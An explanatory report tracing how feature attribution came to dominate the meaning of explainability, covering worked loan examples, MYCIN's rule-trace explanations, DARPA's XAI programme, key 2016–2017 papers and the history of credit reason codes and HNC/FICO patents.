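# How feature attribution became the default meaning of explainability

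## What is feature attribution, and what else can explaining a model mean?

Feature attribution is a way of explaining one output of a machine-learning model. It gives each input to the model a score for its part in that output. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, describe an applicant whom a bank refuses a loan: 32 years old, with an income of $50,000 a year and $4,000 in a current account. Suppose that the bank's model rates applicants from 0 to 1 and that the bank lends at 0.50 or above. This applicant gets 0.30, and the average applicant gets 0.58. With these illustrative figures, a feature attribution for the refusal could look like this:

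| Feature | Applicant's value | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Account balance | $4,000 | −0.26 |
| Age | 32 | −0.03 |
| Income | $50,000 | +0.01 |

The scores add up to −0.28, the difference between this applicant and the average one. Nearly all of it comes from the low balance.

### The basic terms

In this report, a model is a function that takes in facts about a case and returns a number. A computer trains the model by adjusting it until it fits a large set of past cases. Each fact the model takes in is called a feature. Tabular data has a row for each person and a column for each named feature. In an image the features are pixels, and in a text they are words. The number the model returns is called the prediction. Here the prediction is a rating, which the bank turns into a yes or a no by comparing it with a threshold.

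*One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019), a paper from IBM Research, calls an explanation local if it concerns a single prediction and global if it describes how the whole model behaves. The table above is a local explanation, since another applicant would get different scores. Feature scores can also be global. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) illustrates the difference with a medical model, where a global method gives age one fixed importance and a local method gives it a separate score for each patient.

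Arya and colleagues also separate post-hoc explanations from directly interpretable models. A post-hoc explanation comes from a second method applied to a model after training, whereas people can follow an interpretable model directly. A small decision tree is the usual example of an interpretable model. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, built a larger interpretable model for credit. They used a dataset from the credit-scoring company FICO, with about 10,000 applications for home equity credit and 23 features for each. Their model works like a points table. One feature is a risk estimate from an outside source, and an applicant with an estimate of 33 gets 0.782 + 0.748 + 0.595 + 0.768 − 1.094 = 1.799 points for it. The model turns the points into ten partial risk ratings, for matters such as missed payments or length of credit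 history, and a weighted sum of those ratings gives the final risk.

A model of this kind can produce a list of main factors from its own arithmetic. For one person with a predicted default risk of 95.2%, Chen and colleagues read off four factors, two about missed payments and two about a short credit history. So a list of factors doesn't have to be post-hoc. But LIME and SHAP, the two best-known feature attribution methods, are post-hoc, and people use them mostly on models nobody can read directly.

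### Feature attribution as a function

*Partial Order in Chaos* (2021) defines a feature attribution as a function of two things, a model and an input, that returns one number for each feature. For a model f with d features and an input x, the result is the list

φ(f, x) = (φ₁, φ₂, …, φ_d).

Many methods, including SHAP, also require the scores to sum to a fixed total. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of such methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) write the usual total as f(x) − f(x′), where x′ is a baseline, the reference input against which the method measures each contribution. The baseline can also come from a whole population, as in the loan example, where it is the average rating of all applicants. If the bank had compared the applicant only with people it had narrowly approved, the scores would have been different for the same person and the same model.

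Attribution is easiest to calculate when the model is a weighted sum of its features. Each feature's score is then its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average. If each $1,000 in the account adds 0.02 to the rating, and the average applicant has $17,000, a balance of $4,000 scores 0.02 × (4 − 17) = −0.26. Such a model is already interpretable, and the attribution only rearranges information that is readable from the weights. If the effect of the balance depends on income, the balance has no single weight. An attribution method then needs a rule for dividing the joint effect between the two features, and LIME and SHAP use different rules.

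### Six other explanations of the same refusal

Sarpong and Commey treat attribution as a narrow problem, splitting one prediction into contributions from features, and explanation as a broader category. The refused applicant or the bank's staff could receive any of the following instead of the scores. The $14,000 in the third row comes from Günther and colleagues, and the other entries are invented.

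| Kind of explanation | Example for the refused loan | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | The model refuses everyone with a balance under $5,000 and an income under $60,000. | What general pattern does this refusal belong to? |
| Similar past case | An earlier borrower was 33, earned $48,000, had $3,500 in the account and fell behind on payments. | Who else looked like this, and what became of them? |
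| Counterfactual | With $14,000 in the account, the applicant would have got the loan. | What would have had to be different? |
| Influential training examples | Without forty records of young borrowers who defaulted, the model would have rated this applicant higher. | Which past data led the model to this result? |
| Human concept | The rating drops as the model's internal state moves towards "no cushion against a bad month". | Does the model respond to an idea that people have a name for? |
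| Internal computation | The middle layers work out how many months of income the balance would cover, and later layers turn that into a rating. | By what steps does the model get from the inputs to the output? |

Chen and colleagues produced the first two kinds on the FICO data. Their rule-finder looks for a short set of conditions that the applicant meets but no past applicant with the opposite prediction does. One rule covers the 700 people whose outside risk estimate is 63 or less and whose card-type debt is at least 73% of their credit limit. The model predicts a high risk of default for all of them. The shortest rules needed just under three features on average. Chen and colleagues call the rules summaries because each rule describes a pattern in the model's outputs, not how the model calculates them.

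The program then finds similar cases by taking everyone who satisfies the rule, ranking them by how many value ranges they share with the applicant, and showing the top five. In the published example, the model had predicted trouble for all five, and four did fall seriously behind on their payments. A loan officer learns something from these cases about how far to trust the prediction, and learns it more directly than from any of the other explanations.

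*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, gives the best-known form of the counterfactual. Its example is a person refused a loan on an income of £30,000 who would have got it on £45,000. The method looks for the smallest change that would produce the wanted outcome, though several different changes may work, and a person may be better served by hearing more than one. In the weighted-sum version of the loan, the counterfactual and the feature scores come from the same weights. Another $10,000 in the account adds 10 × 0.02 = 0.20 and raises the rating from 0.30 to 0.50, the bank's cutoff. The feature score of −0.26 measures how far the balance pulled the rating below the average, while the counterfactual gives the balance needed to reach the cutoff, $14,000.

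Arya and colleagues group the counterfactual with LIME and SHAP as a feature-based explanation, rather than listing it separately, since it also refers to the applicant's features. But it returns a changed input and no scores, so it falls outside the definition of feature attribution given above. How much the field appears to have narrowed depends slightly on whether counterfactuals are grouped with feature attribution.

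Another way to explain a model's prediction about an applicant is to identify the training records that influenced it. The direct test is to delete one record, retrain the model and see how much the prediction changes. Doing this for thousands of records takes a lot of computing, so researchers often use an approximation called the influence function, which estimates how the model would change if one record counted slightly more or less. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) interprets a positive influence score to mean that removing the record should make the model less confident in its prediction. *Model-Agnostic Explanations using Minimal Forcing Subsets* (2020) applied a related method to a borrower in the FICO data who had a good payment record but whom a model had marked as a bad risk. The training records that supported the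 mistake were mostly those of bad payers similar to this borrower, along with a few less similar good payers. Someone who wants to correct the model then knows which records to inspect.

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced a way to test whether a human concept affects a neural network's output. A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers (the activations) into another. For the loan, an analyst would collect files of people with no cushion against a bad month, along with a random set of files. The network processes both sets, and a simple classifier learns to tell them apart by the activations at one layer. The classifier gives a direction in those activations that represents the concept. For each case in a class, the analyst then calculates whether a small step in that direction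 would raise or lower the output. The concept's score is the share of cases in which the step would raise it. Any random set of files also yields a direction, so Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times, and discard concepts whose scores are not consistent.

Their own examples were images, such as the effect of stripes on the prediction "zebra", but the approach also works on tables. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) applied the method to a network that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000, using attributes from the table as concepts. Knauer and Rodner's *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) looked for concepts in single units of TabPFN, a large pre-trained model for tabular data. On hospital emergency records, they found a unit that responded to one group of diagnoses, congenital malformations, with a selectivity of 0.73 on a scale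 from 0 to 1. They call this selectivity moderate, and only two of their four prediction tasks gave a statistically significant result.

An account of internal computation is the most demanding of the six, and it is the aim of mechanistic interpretability. For tabular models, this work is recent and so far limited to simple arithmetic. In *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass*, Gupta, Sethi and Kumar (2026) gave TabPFN data in which the right answer was always a·b + c, then tried to read the product a·b out of each layer with a simple linear formula. The product was easy to recover in the middle layers and harder to recover towards the end, as expected if the model multiplies first and adds afterwards. But being able to read a quantity from a layer does not prove that the model uses it. In *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) switched off parts of a later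 version of the model one at a time. On the same formula, removing one component in the first layer disturbed the output about five times as much as removing any other. Neither study explained a credit decision, but the last row of the table shows what such an explanation might look like if the methods get that far.

The word "attribution" alone can be misleading because it doesn't specify what is being scored. Feature attribution scores a model's input features, but Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* that training records and internal components can be scored too, using largely the same techniques: removing something and observing the output, following gradients, or fitting a linear approximation.

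The kind of explanation people want depends on their role. Arya and colleagues use lending as an example. A loan officer who wants to check the model's recommendation looks at similar past applicants. A refused applicant wants to know what to change. A bank executive has little interest in single cases and wants a simplified picture of the whole model. For the executive, Arya and colleagues suggest a second, readable model that imitates the first.

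### The claim that explainability narrowed

Despite this variety, "explainability" became nearly synonymous with feature attribution in some circles. This claim has three versions, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to the others.

In the first version, feature attribution is the method people use most. Surveys and counts of papers or software can test this. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project that involved explanations, and 24 of them (70.6%) had used feature attribution. The sample is small, and everyone in it already worked with explanation methods. *Explainable AI needs formalization* calls feature attribution the "predominant" paradigm in research. It still defines explainable AI as an umbrella term that covers insight into models, training data and individual inputs, so the term can keep its wider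 meaning even when one method dominates the field.

In the second version, which concerns that name, people came to say "explain the model" and mean "score its features" without noticing that they had made a choice. Evidence for this has to come from how people use the word in papers, manuals and job descriptions when they aren't arguing about its meaning. *From SHAP Scores to Feature Importance Scores* (2024) comes close in its opening sentence, which describes assigning relative importance to features as a central goal of explainable AI. It does not fully equate the two, because "a central goal" leaves room for others.

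According to the third version, feature scores became the accepted proof of compliance. A firm with a legal duty to explain its decisions could produce a list of scores, and regulators, auditors or courts would accept that it had met the duty. Only legal texts, official guidance and the conduct of supervisors can establish this, because feature scores can be popular among practitioners for reasons other than compliance. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, only three respondents (8.8%) named compliance with regulations among the goals of their explanations. Far more wanted to understand patterns in their data, increase trust or find faults in a model.

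## What did researchers mean by an explanation before 2016?

In the 1970s and 1980s, explaining a program's conclusion usually meant showing the reasoning that produced it. The programs were expert systems, collections of if-then rules that researchers wrote with the help of specialists. One of the best known was MYCIN, developed at Stanford to identify the bacteria causing an infection and recommend antibiotics.

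### How MYCIN's explanations worked

*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, gives a typical rule from the program MYCIN: if an organism is gram-negative (the result of a standard staining test) and round, there is strong evidence, with a certainty of 0.8, that it is *Neisseria*. MYCIN worked backwards through rules like this. To identify an organism, it tried every rule that could conclude something about the organism's identity. If a rule depended on an unknown fact, finding that fact became a new goal, and the program either tried further rules or asked the doctor. It recorded each goal, each rule it tried and, when a rule failed, which condition was not met.

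In one consultation, MYCIN asked whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital. The doctor typed WHY, and the program printed the rule it was working on: the organism was gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to live with or without oxygen, so if the infection came from outside the hospital, the organism probably belonged to the family Enterobacteriaceae. A second WHY went one level up the record and showed that MYCIN needed the family to identify the organism. The command HOW went down the record instead. The program cited Rule 27 for the fact about oxygen, and printed "You said so" with the question number for the staining result.

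Doctors could also ask about conclusions MYCIN had rejected. When one asked why it had ruled out streptococcus, the program displayed the reason: only one rule could have identified the organism as streptococcus, and that rule required a round organism, but the patient's was rod-shaped.

MYCIN came closest to feature attribution when it answered questions about a single input. When a doctor asked how it had used the organism's need for oxygen, the program listed three rules that had used the fact, five that had failed because of it, and nine that would have used it but had not succeeded. The doctor could then read any of those rules, but MYCIN gave no score for how much the fact had mattered overall.

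These commands grew out of a debugging tool. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, in which MYCIN's developers look back on the project, recounts that Edward Shortliffe had added a command to display the current rule in the programming language LISP. The team realised that an English translation would help doctors too, and Randall Davis developed the command into WHY and added HOW. In a later survey, 200 physicians rated high-quality explanations as the most important requirement for such a program. The developers eventually listed five purposes for explanations: understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion.

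MYCIN's explanations were almost guaranteed to be faithful, because they were translations of the rules the program had run. The complaints that followed were not about faithfulness.

### Why a trace of the rules was not enough

William Clancey tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. One rule was not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to a child under eight. As Clancey explains in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (1983), the program could print this rule but not the reason for it, which is that the drug settles in developing bones and discolours the permanent teeth. The rules left out the reason because MYCIN could prescribe correctly without it. Doctors often struggled to justify their own rules as well, because the steps between the evidence and the conclusion are the same from one patient to the next and experts no longer go through them.

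The order of MYCIN's questions was a problem too. The program tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, which was the order people had entered them in. A student who asked why MYCIN had considered one hypothesis before another would therefore have learned nothing about medicine from the true answer.

Clancey's remedy was to connect each rule to a general account of how infections develop. A demonstration program did this for MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules on bacterial meningitis. For a rule linking alcoholism to one type of the disease, it explained that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs and also weakens the patient's defences.

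Swartout's *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (1981) describes a program that advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in excess. In informal trials, medical students and fellows asked both how the program had calculated its figures and why it recommended a lower dose. The program could report that it set a reduction factor of 0.75 when a patient's blood calcium was above 10, but not that high calcium and digitalis disturb the heart's rhythm in the same way and are dangerous together. Swartout compares this to baking a cake without knowing why the recipe includes baking powder. A cook can follow the recipe but gets stuck when he has to depart from it. Doctors face the same difficulty with an unusual patient, for whom a normally sound rule may be wrong.

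Swartout's solution was XPLAIN, a system that generated the digitalis program from medical facts about causes and from general principles, such as giving less of a drug when something in the patient makes its harmful effects worse. XPLAIN recorded how each step of the program followed from those facts and principles, so it could answer a "why" question with the medical reason as well as the step.

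### What learned models took away

All these explanations relied on rules, or at least underlying knowledge, that people had written. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), a call for proposals from the US Defense Department's research agency, explains why the field moved on. Rule-based systems cost too much to build and handled real-world complexity poorly. Machine learning was more effective, but its models developed their own internal representations, which were harder to explain.

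An engineer can record every calculation a neural network makes between input and output, but this trace consists of numbers, and nothing in it is labelled "gram-negative" or "high calcium". Swartout had already pointed out that a trace is only readable if the program's variables stand for things the user knows about, and training doesn't guarantee that. There is also no author who knows the reasons for a network's weights. Someone who questioned the tetracycline rule could look up the pharmacology, whereas a weight has its value because that value helped to reduce errors on the training data. In a model of tabular data, the input columns keep their familiar names, so they are an obvious place to start an explanation.

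### What DARPA asked for

DARPA wanted explanations for people who depend on a system's output, such as an intelligence analyst deciding which of an algorithm's alerts to investigate. It divided the research into three parts: explainable models, interfaces for presenting explanations, and the psychology of explanation.

The call suggested three strategies for the models. "Deep explanation" meant changing neural networks so that their internal features were easier to explain, or training a second network to describe the first one's decisions. "Interpretable models" included short rule lists and models of cause and effect. "Model induction" meant experimenting with a black box and inferring a simpler model that approximates it. DARPA's example was LIME, which had appeared earlier that year. Applicants could also combine the strategies or propose something different.

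The interface was supposed to let users question an explanation and ask for more detail, much as MYCIN's commands had done. DARPA also planned to fund at least one team to summarise psychological theories of explanation and build a computational model that could predict which explanations would be effective. In the tests, people would use the explanations while carrying out tasks. DARPA ranked explaining individual decisions, which would include giving feature scores for a single prediction, as the most basic capability. It ranked explaining the whole model's strengths and weaknesses higher, and helping users find and correct the model's mistakes highest.

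*DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) presents the aim as six questions that a user should be able to answer: why the system did something, why it didn't do something else, when it succeeds, when it fails, when to trust it, and how to correct an error. A feature attribution offers an answer to the first. It helps with the second only if its baseline matches the alternative the user has in mind, and it doesn't directly address the other four. Yet the diagram that accompanies these questions shows a system explaining the label "cat" by listing fur, whiskers and claws. This isn't strictly feature attribution, because these are human concepts that the system would have to find in the pixels. But it shows how naturally people picture an explanation as a list of factors, even in a programme with much wider aims.

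### Did DARPA make post-hoc methods mainstream?

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that DARPA funded post-hoc techniques like LIME and Grad-CAM, and that models interpretable by design became something of an afterthought. Grad-CAM highlights the parts of an image that influenced a classifier.

DARPA's programme did not produce LIME or Grad-CAM, though it could have paid for later work in the same style. Its call cites LIME as existing research, and Grad-CAM appeared in October 2016, before the funded teams began work in May 2017. Interpretable models were also one of the programme's three named strategies. The teams that Gunning and Aha describe had mixed approaches. One at Berkeley worked on post-hoc explanations and on networks with a structure that people could understand. Another, led by Charles River Analytics, added and removed human concepts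 to build a causal model of what a network was doing. By the end of the programme in 2021, its teams had also produced heat maps that score the pixels of an image, so feature attribution was part of the work but not its purpose.

A better case for DARPA's influence rests on the call's assumption that accuracy and explainability are inherently in tension, with deep learning at the accurate extreme and decision trees at the explainable one. Gunning and Aha illustrate the trade-off with a graph they call notional. Anyone who accepts the trade-off has a reason to keep the accurate black box and explain it afterwards. The call also recommends model induction on the grounds that it could work for almost any machine learning application, an advantage it doesn't mention for the other two strategies. The call may well have encouraged post-hoc methods, though the documents can't show how many researchers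 it swayed.

In their glossary, Afroogh and colleagues describe explainable AI as explaining a black box with "a second approximate model or variable importance measure". They acknowledge that broader definitions exist and that theirs is narrow, but they also say they are adopting DARPA's framework. Gunning and Aha give DARPA's definition as a system that can explain its rationale, describe its strengths and weaknesses, and convey how it will behave in future. A readable rule list could meet that definition without any second model. By 2026, the term could therefore refer to a much smaller set of methods than it had in the DARPA programme that helped make it famous.

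### Three papers from 2016 and 2017

As the meaning of explanation began to narrow, three widely read papers examined what an explanation should achieve. Zachary Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) argues that researchers used "interpretability" to mean several different things. Some meant transparency, which has several levels: a person can work through the whole model by hand, each part has an intuitive meaning, or the training procedure is well understood. Others meant post-hoc explanations, such as a verbal description, a picture, a similar example or an account of the model's behaviour near one input.

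In Lipton's terms, a list of feature scores from LIME or SHAP is only a post-hoc explanation. It provides no transparency at any level, because the model is as hard to read as before. Lipton doesn't reject post-hoc explanations, and points out that people's accounts of their own decisions are probably of this kind. But such accounts can be plausible and misleading, as when an admissions office says it chose applicants for "leadership" when its choices reflect discrimination. Lipton advises anyone who calls a model interpretable to specify which sense they mean.

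In *Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim argue that people need an explanation when they can't fully specify what they want from a system, as with safety or fairness. If the goal is completely specified and well tested, accuracy may be enough. They propose three ways to evaluate explanations. The most demanding tests them with real users doing their real work, such as doctors making diagnoses. A less demanding test gives ordinary people a simplified task, such as predicting the model's output from the input and the explanation. The least demanding involves no people and measures a stand-in for explanation quality, such as the depth of a decision tree.

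By this standard, a list of feature scores can't be called good or bad until someone has tested it on a task. The loan from the previous section shows how it could fail the prediction test. The applicant's balance of $4,000 has a score of −0.26. Suppose a loan officer has to predict what the rating would be if the balance were $9,000. In the weighted-sum model, each extra $1,000 adds 0.02, so the rating would rise from 0.30 to 0.40. But another model might subtract the same 0.26 for any balance below $10,000, and the rating would stay at 0.30. The applicant's scores would be the same under both models, so the officer couldn't tell from them which prediction was right.

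Tim Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) examines how people explain things to each other. Miller reviewed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, and complained that most research on explainable AI relied on the researchers' own intuitions about good explanations. One of the main findings is that everyday explanations are contrastive. People who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of some particular alternative. In Miller's example, a person asks why a program labelled a picture as a spider and not a beetle, and the useful answer is that the animal has eight legs while beetles have six. The loan scores contrast the refused applicant with the average applicant, but the refused applicant wants to know why the bank said no instead of yes.

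Explanations are also social, in that they are part of a conversation, and a good one takes account of what the listener already knows. In the spider example, the person then asks how the program knows that spiders have eight legs. MYCIN's users could ask follow-up questions like this, within the limits of its rules, but a table of scores is the same for every reader and provides no way to ask them.

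Feature scores match Miller's description most closely in being selective. People rarely want every cause and are content with one or two, so a list of only the largest scores is at least a familiar length. But people don't select causes by size alone. They favour what is unusual, or what someone could have done differently, and a loan applicant may care more about a small factor that is easy to change than a large one that isn't. US lenders had already been selecting causes this way for decades, in the short lists of reason codes they sent to people they had refused.

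## Where did the practice of giving a short list of factors come from?

US lenders began sending lists of reasons in the 1970s, after Congress gave applicants who were refused credit a right to know why. Many lenders already used credit scorecards, which made it easy to produce a list of factors.

### How a credit scorecard works

A scorecard is a table that gives a fixed number of points to each possible answer on an application form. The lender adds up the applicant's points and compares the total with a pass mark, which a clerk could do by hand. The company Fair, Isaac, now FICO, sold its first scorecards in the late 1950s.

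The points come from the lender's past accounts. Suppose that 40% of the borrowers who repaid owned their homes, against 20% of those who defaulted. Learning that an applicant owns a home then doubles the odds that she will repay. Odds multiply while points add, so the analyst takes a logarithm. On a scale where every 20 points double the odds, a homeowner gets

20 × log₂(0.40 / 0.20) = 20 points.

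An answer that is equally common in both groups gets no points, and one that is half as common among good payers loses 20 points. Lenders usually shift the scale so that nobody sees a negative number. Analysts also tend to fit the points for all the questions together. Homeowners often have long credit histories, so calculating the points for each question separately would count the same evidence twice.

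In a simple scorecard, the points for one answer never depend on the other answers. A tenant gets the same points for renting no matter how much she owes. So once someone has decided what to compare an answer with, they can work out its effect on the total by subtraction.

### Why lenders had to give reasons

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 prohibited lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. In 1976 Congress added race, religion, age and other grounds, and gave refused applicants the right to a statement of reasons. The Senate Banking Committee's report on the bill gave two main arguments for this right. Lenders who knew they would have to explain themselves would be less likely to discriminate. Applicants would also learn where their credit was weak, and could correct a lender who had relied on wrong information. The committee's examples of useful reasons were a short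 time living in the area, a recent change of job and too much existing debt. Each example names a single factor in a few words, as the later lists did, although nobody had yet worked out how to produce such lists from a scorecard.

The Federal Reserve Board wrote the detailed rules, known as Regulation B. In its summary of the draft, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York (1976) described a new term, "adverse action", for decisions that would oblige a lender to give reasons. These decisions included refusing credit in an amount and on terms that the applicant would accept. The reasons had to be specific, so a lender couldn't just tell applicants that they had failed to reach the qualifying score.

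A loan officer who had turned someone down for a particular reason could write it in the letter. A scorecard made this harder, because an applicant might lose a few points on every question and fall short without any single answer being responsible. But the lender had to give reasons either way. The Federal Reserve Board still wrote in its 2008 commentary that the Act covers all methods of evaluating credit, "whether performed judgmentally or by use of a credit scoring system".

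### The 1982 interpretation

In October 1982, after two rounds of about 300 comments, the Board published an interpretation of Regulation B that dealt with the scorecard problem. It approved two methods of choosing the reasons. Both compare the applicant's points on each factor with an average, and both pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below it:

gap = applicant's points − average points of the comparison group.

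The first method uses applicants who reached or slightly exceeded the pass mark as the comparison group, and the second uses all applicants.

The choice can change the main reason for a refusal. In this invented example, the pass mark is 200 and the applicant has 170.

| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Gap | Average of all applicants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 60 | 80 | −20 | 78 | −18 |
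| Residence | 20 | 30 | −10 | 45 | −25 |
| References | 40 | 35 | +5 | 42 | −2 |
| Debt | 50 | 57 | −7 | 55 | −5 |
| Total | 170 | 202 | −32 | 220 | −50 |

The applicant's main problem is payment history when compared with people who just passed, but residence when compared with all applicants. Both answers are calculated correctly. People who just passed also have low residence points, so the applicant doesn't stand out among them on that factor. References could appear as a fourth reason in the comparison with all applicants, but not in the comparison with people who just passed, because the applicant did better on references than they did.

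The gaps in each column add up to the difference between the applicant's total and the group's, just as the scores did for the refused loan at the start. These gaps are feature attributions, though they aren't called that, and for an additive scorecard they equal the Shapley values for the same baseline. The first method comes closer to explaining why the applicant was refused rather than approved, because it compares the applicant with people who were only just approved.

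Neither list shows the applicant how to get the loan. The applicant is 30 points short. Raising payment history to the average of those who just passed would add only 20 points, and raising residence to the average of all applicants would add only 25. The applicant would have to improve on more than the top factor, and a list of factor names doesn't include that information.

The Board also advised that giving more than four reasons would hardly help the applicant, though it set no fixed number. In 2003 Congress made a similar limit a requirement for a different document, the credit score disclosure, which had to list the key factors behind the score, generally no more than four.

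Lenders did not have to explain how or why a factor had counted against the applicant, or disclose the points, the average or the pass mark. They could give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the residence was too short. To prepare the letter, a lender calculated a full set of signed scores and discarded most of them.

Lenders did have to give the real reasons. If the age of the applicant's car had lost the applicant the most points, the lender had to name it, even if the applicant couldn't see what an old car had to do with repaying a loan. This requirement to be faithful to the scorecard was stricter than anything the Board required about making the reasons understandable. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas' *Equal Credit Opportunity; Revision of Regulation B; Official Staff Commentary* (1985) announced a plan to combine the Board's existing interpretations in a staff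 commentary. The two averages and the advice about four reasons became part of that commentary. The consumer bureau now responsible for Regulation B has supplemented it since 2020 with guidance on complex algorithms.

### Reasons for neural-network scores

A neural network has no table of points, so a lender that replaced its scorecard with a network needed another way to get reasons for its decisions. HNC, a San Diego company that sold neural-network software, patented a method in *Neural network having expert system functionality* (Levey, 1995). Levey wrote that explaining a network's loan decisions in terms of the applicant's data was desirable, and that lenders had to give this kind of explanation when they refused a loan. HNC first filed for the patent on 27 July 1990, according to the European version, *A neural network with expert system functionality* (1992).

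For each input, Levey's program asks how the output would change if the value were unknown. With a numerical input, this usually means substituting the average:

contribution of feature j = f(x) − f(x with feature j at its average).

For a refusal, the program reverses the sign so that a positive number always supports the decision. It then rescales the numbers so that the largest has a size of 100. A similar calculation on a scorecard gives the gaps of the 1982 interpretation. Replacing the applicant's 20 residence points with the all-applicant average of 45 raises the total by the same 25 points, from 170 to 195.

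Levey demonstrated the program on a small network that took thirteen facts about each loan applicant and had one hidden layer of three units. The network approved one applicant, who later repaid. Four facts significantly supported the approval. The strongest was the applicant's record on new accounts, and the other three concerned overdue payments. Only the length of time in the credit file counted significantly against approval.

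In a network like this, the contribution of one input depends on the values of the others. Levey regarded that as an advantage because it reflects how the network combines its inputs, but it can also produce misleading scores. For example, a network might refuse anyone with a recent bankruptcy or a recent default. If an applicant has both, setting either one to its average changes nothing, because the other is still enough for a refusal. Both factors get a score of zero, although together they account for the whole decision. Subtracting one factor at a time was safe on a scorecard only because the points were additive.

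Levey's program did much more than score inputs. It could find a minimal set of facts that guaranteed the decision whatever the missing facts were. For the approved applicant, this set contained every known fact except time in the credit file. The program could also turn the network into approximate if-then rules, one of which listed six values that would secure approval regardless of the other seven. When facts were missing, it estimated which one would affect the decision most. Levey called this "expert system functionality" because much of it would have been familiar to MYCIN's users.

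HNC's next use of the method was narrower. In 1992 the company filed a patent application, *Fraud detection using predictive modeling*, for detecting stolen and misused credit cards. In it, Gopinathan, Biafore and colleagues used Levey's technique to identify the inputs that mattered most to a fraud score, and called the results "reason codes". They did not describe a role for the rules or the minimal sets. A fraud analyst saw the reasons on a screen beside the card's recent transactions and decided whether to act, whereas a refused applicant received them in a letter after the decision. A few leading factors suited the analyst, who needed somewhere to start looking.

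Substituting averages was too slow for a system handling thousands of transactions an hour, because the program had to score each transaction again for every input. A network with 100 inputs needed 100 extra runs. Titan (1998), in *Fast explanations of scored observations*, patented a way to do most of the work in advance. For each input, HNC's program sorts past transactions into bins by that input's value and stores each bin's average fraud score. When a new transaction arrives, the program looks up its bin for each input. The main reason is the input whose bin average is closest to the transaction's actual score. The program reports it with a phrase already written for that bin, for example that the purchase took place in a high-risk type of store.

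Suppose a transaction scores 900. Past transactions of a similar size averaged 600, and those in similar shops averaged 850. The type of shop then becomes the first reason. But the program hasn't tested how the network's score would change with a different type of shop. An input that the network doesn't use could come first because it correlates with inputs that the network does use. Titan had completely replaced the calculation, but the analyst still got a short list of factors.

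Fair, Isaac later took over HNC and its patents. FICO's *Explainable AI in Fraud Detection* describes Reason Reporter, the commercial version of the tool in Titan's patent, as explainable AI that the company had been working on since the 1990s. FICO also compared it with LIME on a sample of high-scoring fraud cases. The two methods gave the same top three reasons in 11% of cases and agreed on two of the three in 53%. In one case LIME named the rate of declined PINs, although the card had no PIN declines. FICO's experts preferred Reason Reporter, which FICO sells. The PIN example doesn't prove that LIME was wrong about the network, because LIME tests how the score responds when the inputs change, and a network may respond strongly to PIN declines even on a card that has had none. The low agreement is more useful to know, since an analyst would often receive different reasons for the same score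 depending on which method the software used.

In later patents, firms designed the model itself to produce reasons. Turner, Jordan and Joshua's patent for the credit bureau Equifax covers a neural network that provides both a risk score and "explanation codes" for its inputs. Fahner and Zoldi (2021), in *Fast automatic explanation of scored observations*, describe FICO's aim as concise explanations with a reasonable loss of performance and a reasonable amount of computing. The application's claims include sorting the inputs by "score loss" and showing a set portion of the sorted list.

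Credit modellers have also used a third comparison, the maximum number of points available for each factor. If the maxima in the worked example were 90 for payment history, 60 for residence, 50 for references and 95 for debt, the gaps would be −30, −40, −10 and −45. Debt would now be the main reason, although it came third under both methods in the 1982 interpretation. *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Credit Risk Model Interpretability* (2021) generated reason codes for neural networks with this "points below maximum" method and also applied SHAP to them. In other tests it compared a constrained network's own explanations with those from a simpler stand-in model. Different methods gave different results. Explanations of machine learning models still depended on the choice of comparison, but this is much harder to see than in a four-line scorecard.

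### How "reason codes" became "explanations"

By 2017, companies such as H2O.ai were selling reason codes as part of general machine-learning software. H2O.ai's product, Driverless AI, builds predictive models automatically. In *Machine Learning Interpretability with H2O Driverless AI*, Hall, Gill and colleagues (2017) introduce reason codes with the example of a lender that rejects a credit card application. A lender with a simple linear model can give the exact reasons, and they note that people usually call such explanations "reason codes" when software writes them automatically in plain English. Driverless AI was meant to offer the same for complex models.

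The software did this with K-LIME, a variant of LIME. K-LIME divides the training data into clusters of similar cases and fits a simple linear model in each cluster to imitate the complex model's predictions. It then multiplies each coefficient of the simple model by the customer's value for that feature. Hall and colleagues call the product a "reason code value".

Their example is a credit card customer who went on to default. The complex model gave a 0.740 probability of default, and the simple model gave 0.817. The simple model started from 0.418 and added 0.251 because the customer was two months late on one bill. The next four reasons, two-month delays on other bills, added 0.056, 0.041, 0.037 and 0.019. The remaining features together subtracted 0.005.

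Hall and colleagues consider 0.817 an acceptable approximation of 0.740. But the difference of 0.077 is larger than the contribution of any of the last four reasons, so only the first clearly stands out from the error. All five reasons also reflect the same fact, that the customer kept paying late. Hall and colleagues warn that a linear approximation will sometimes be unsuitable, and advise users to check how well it fits before relying on the codes.

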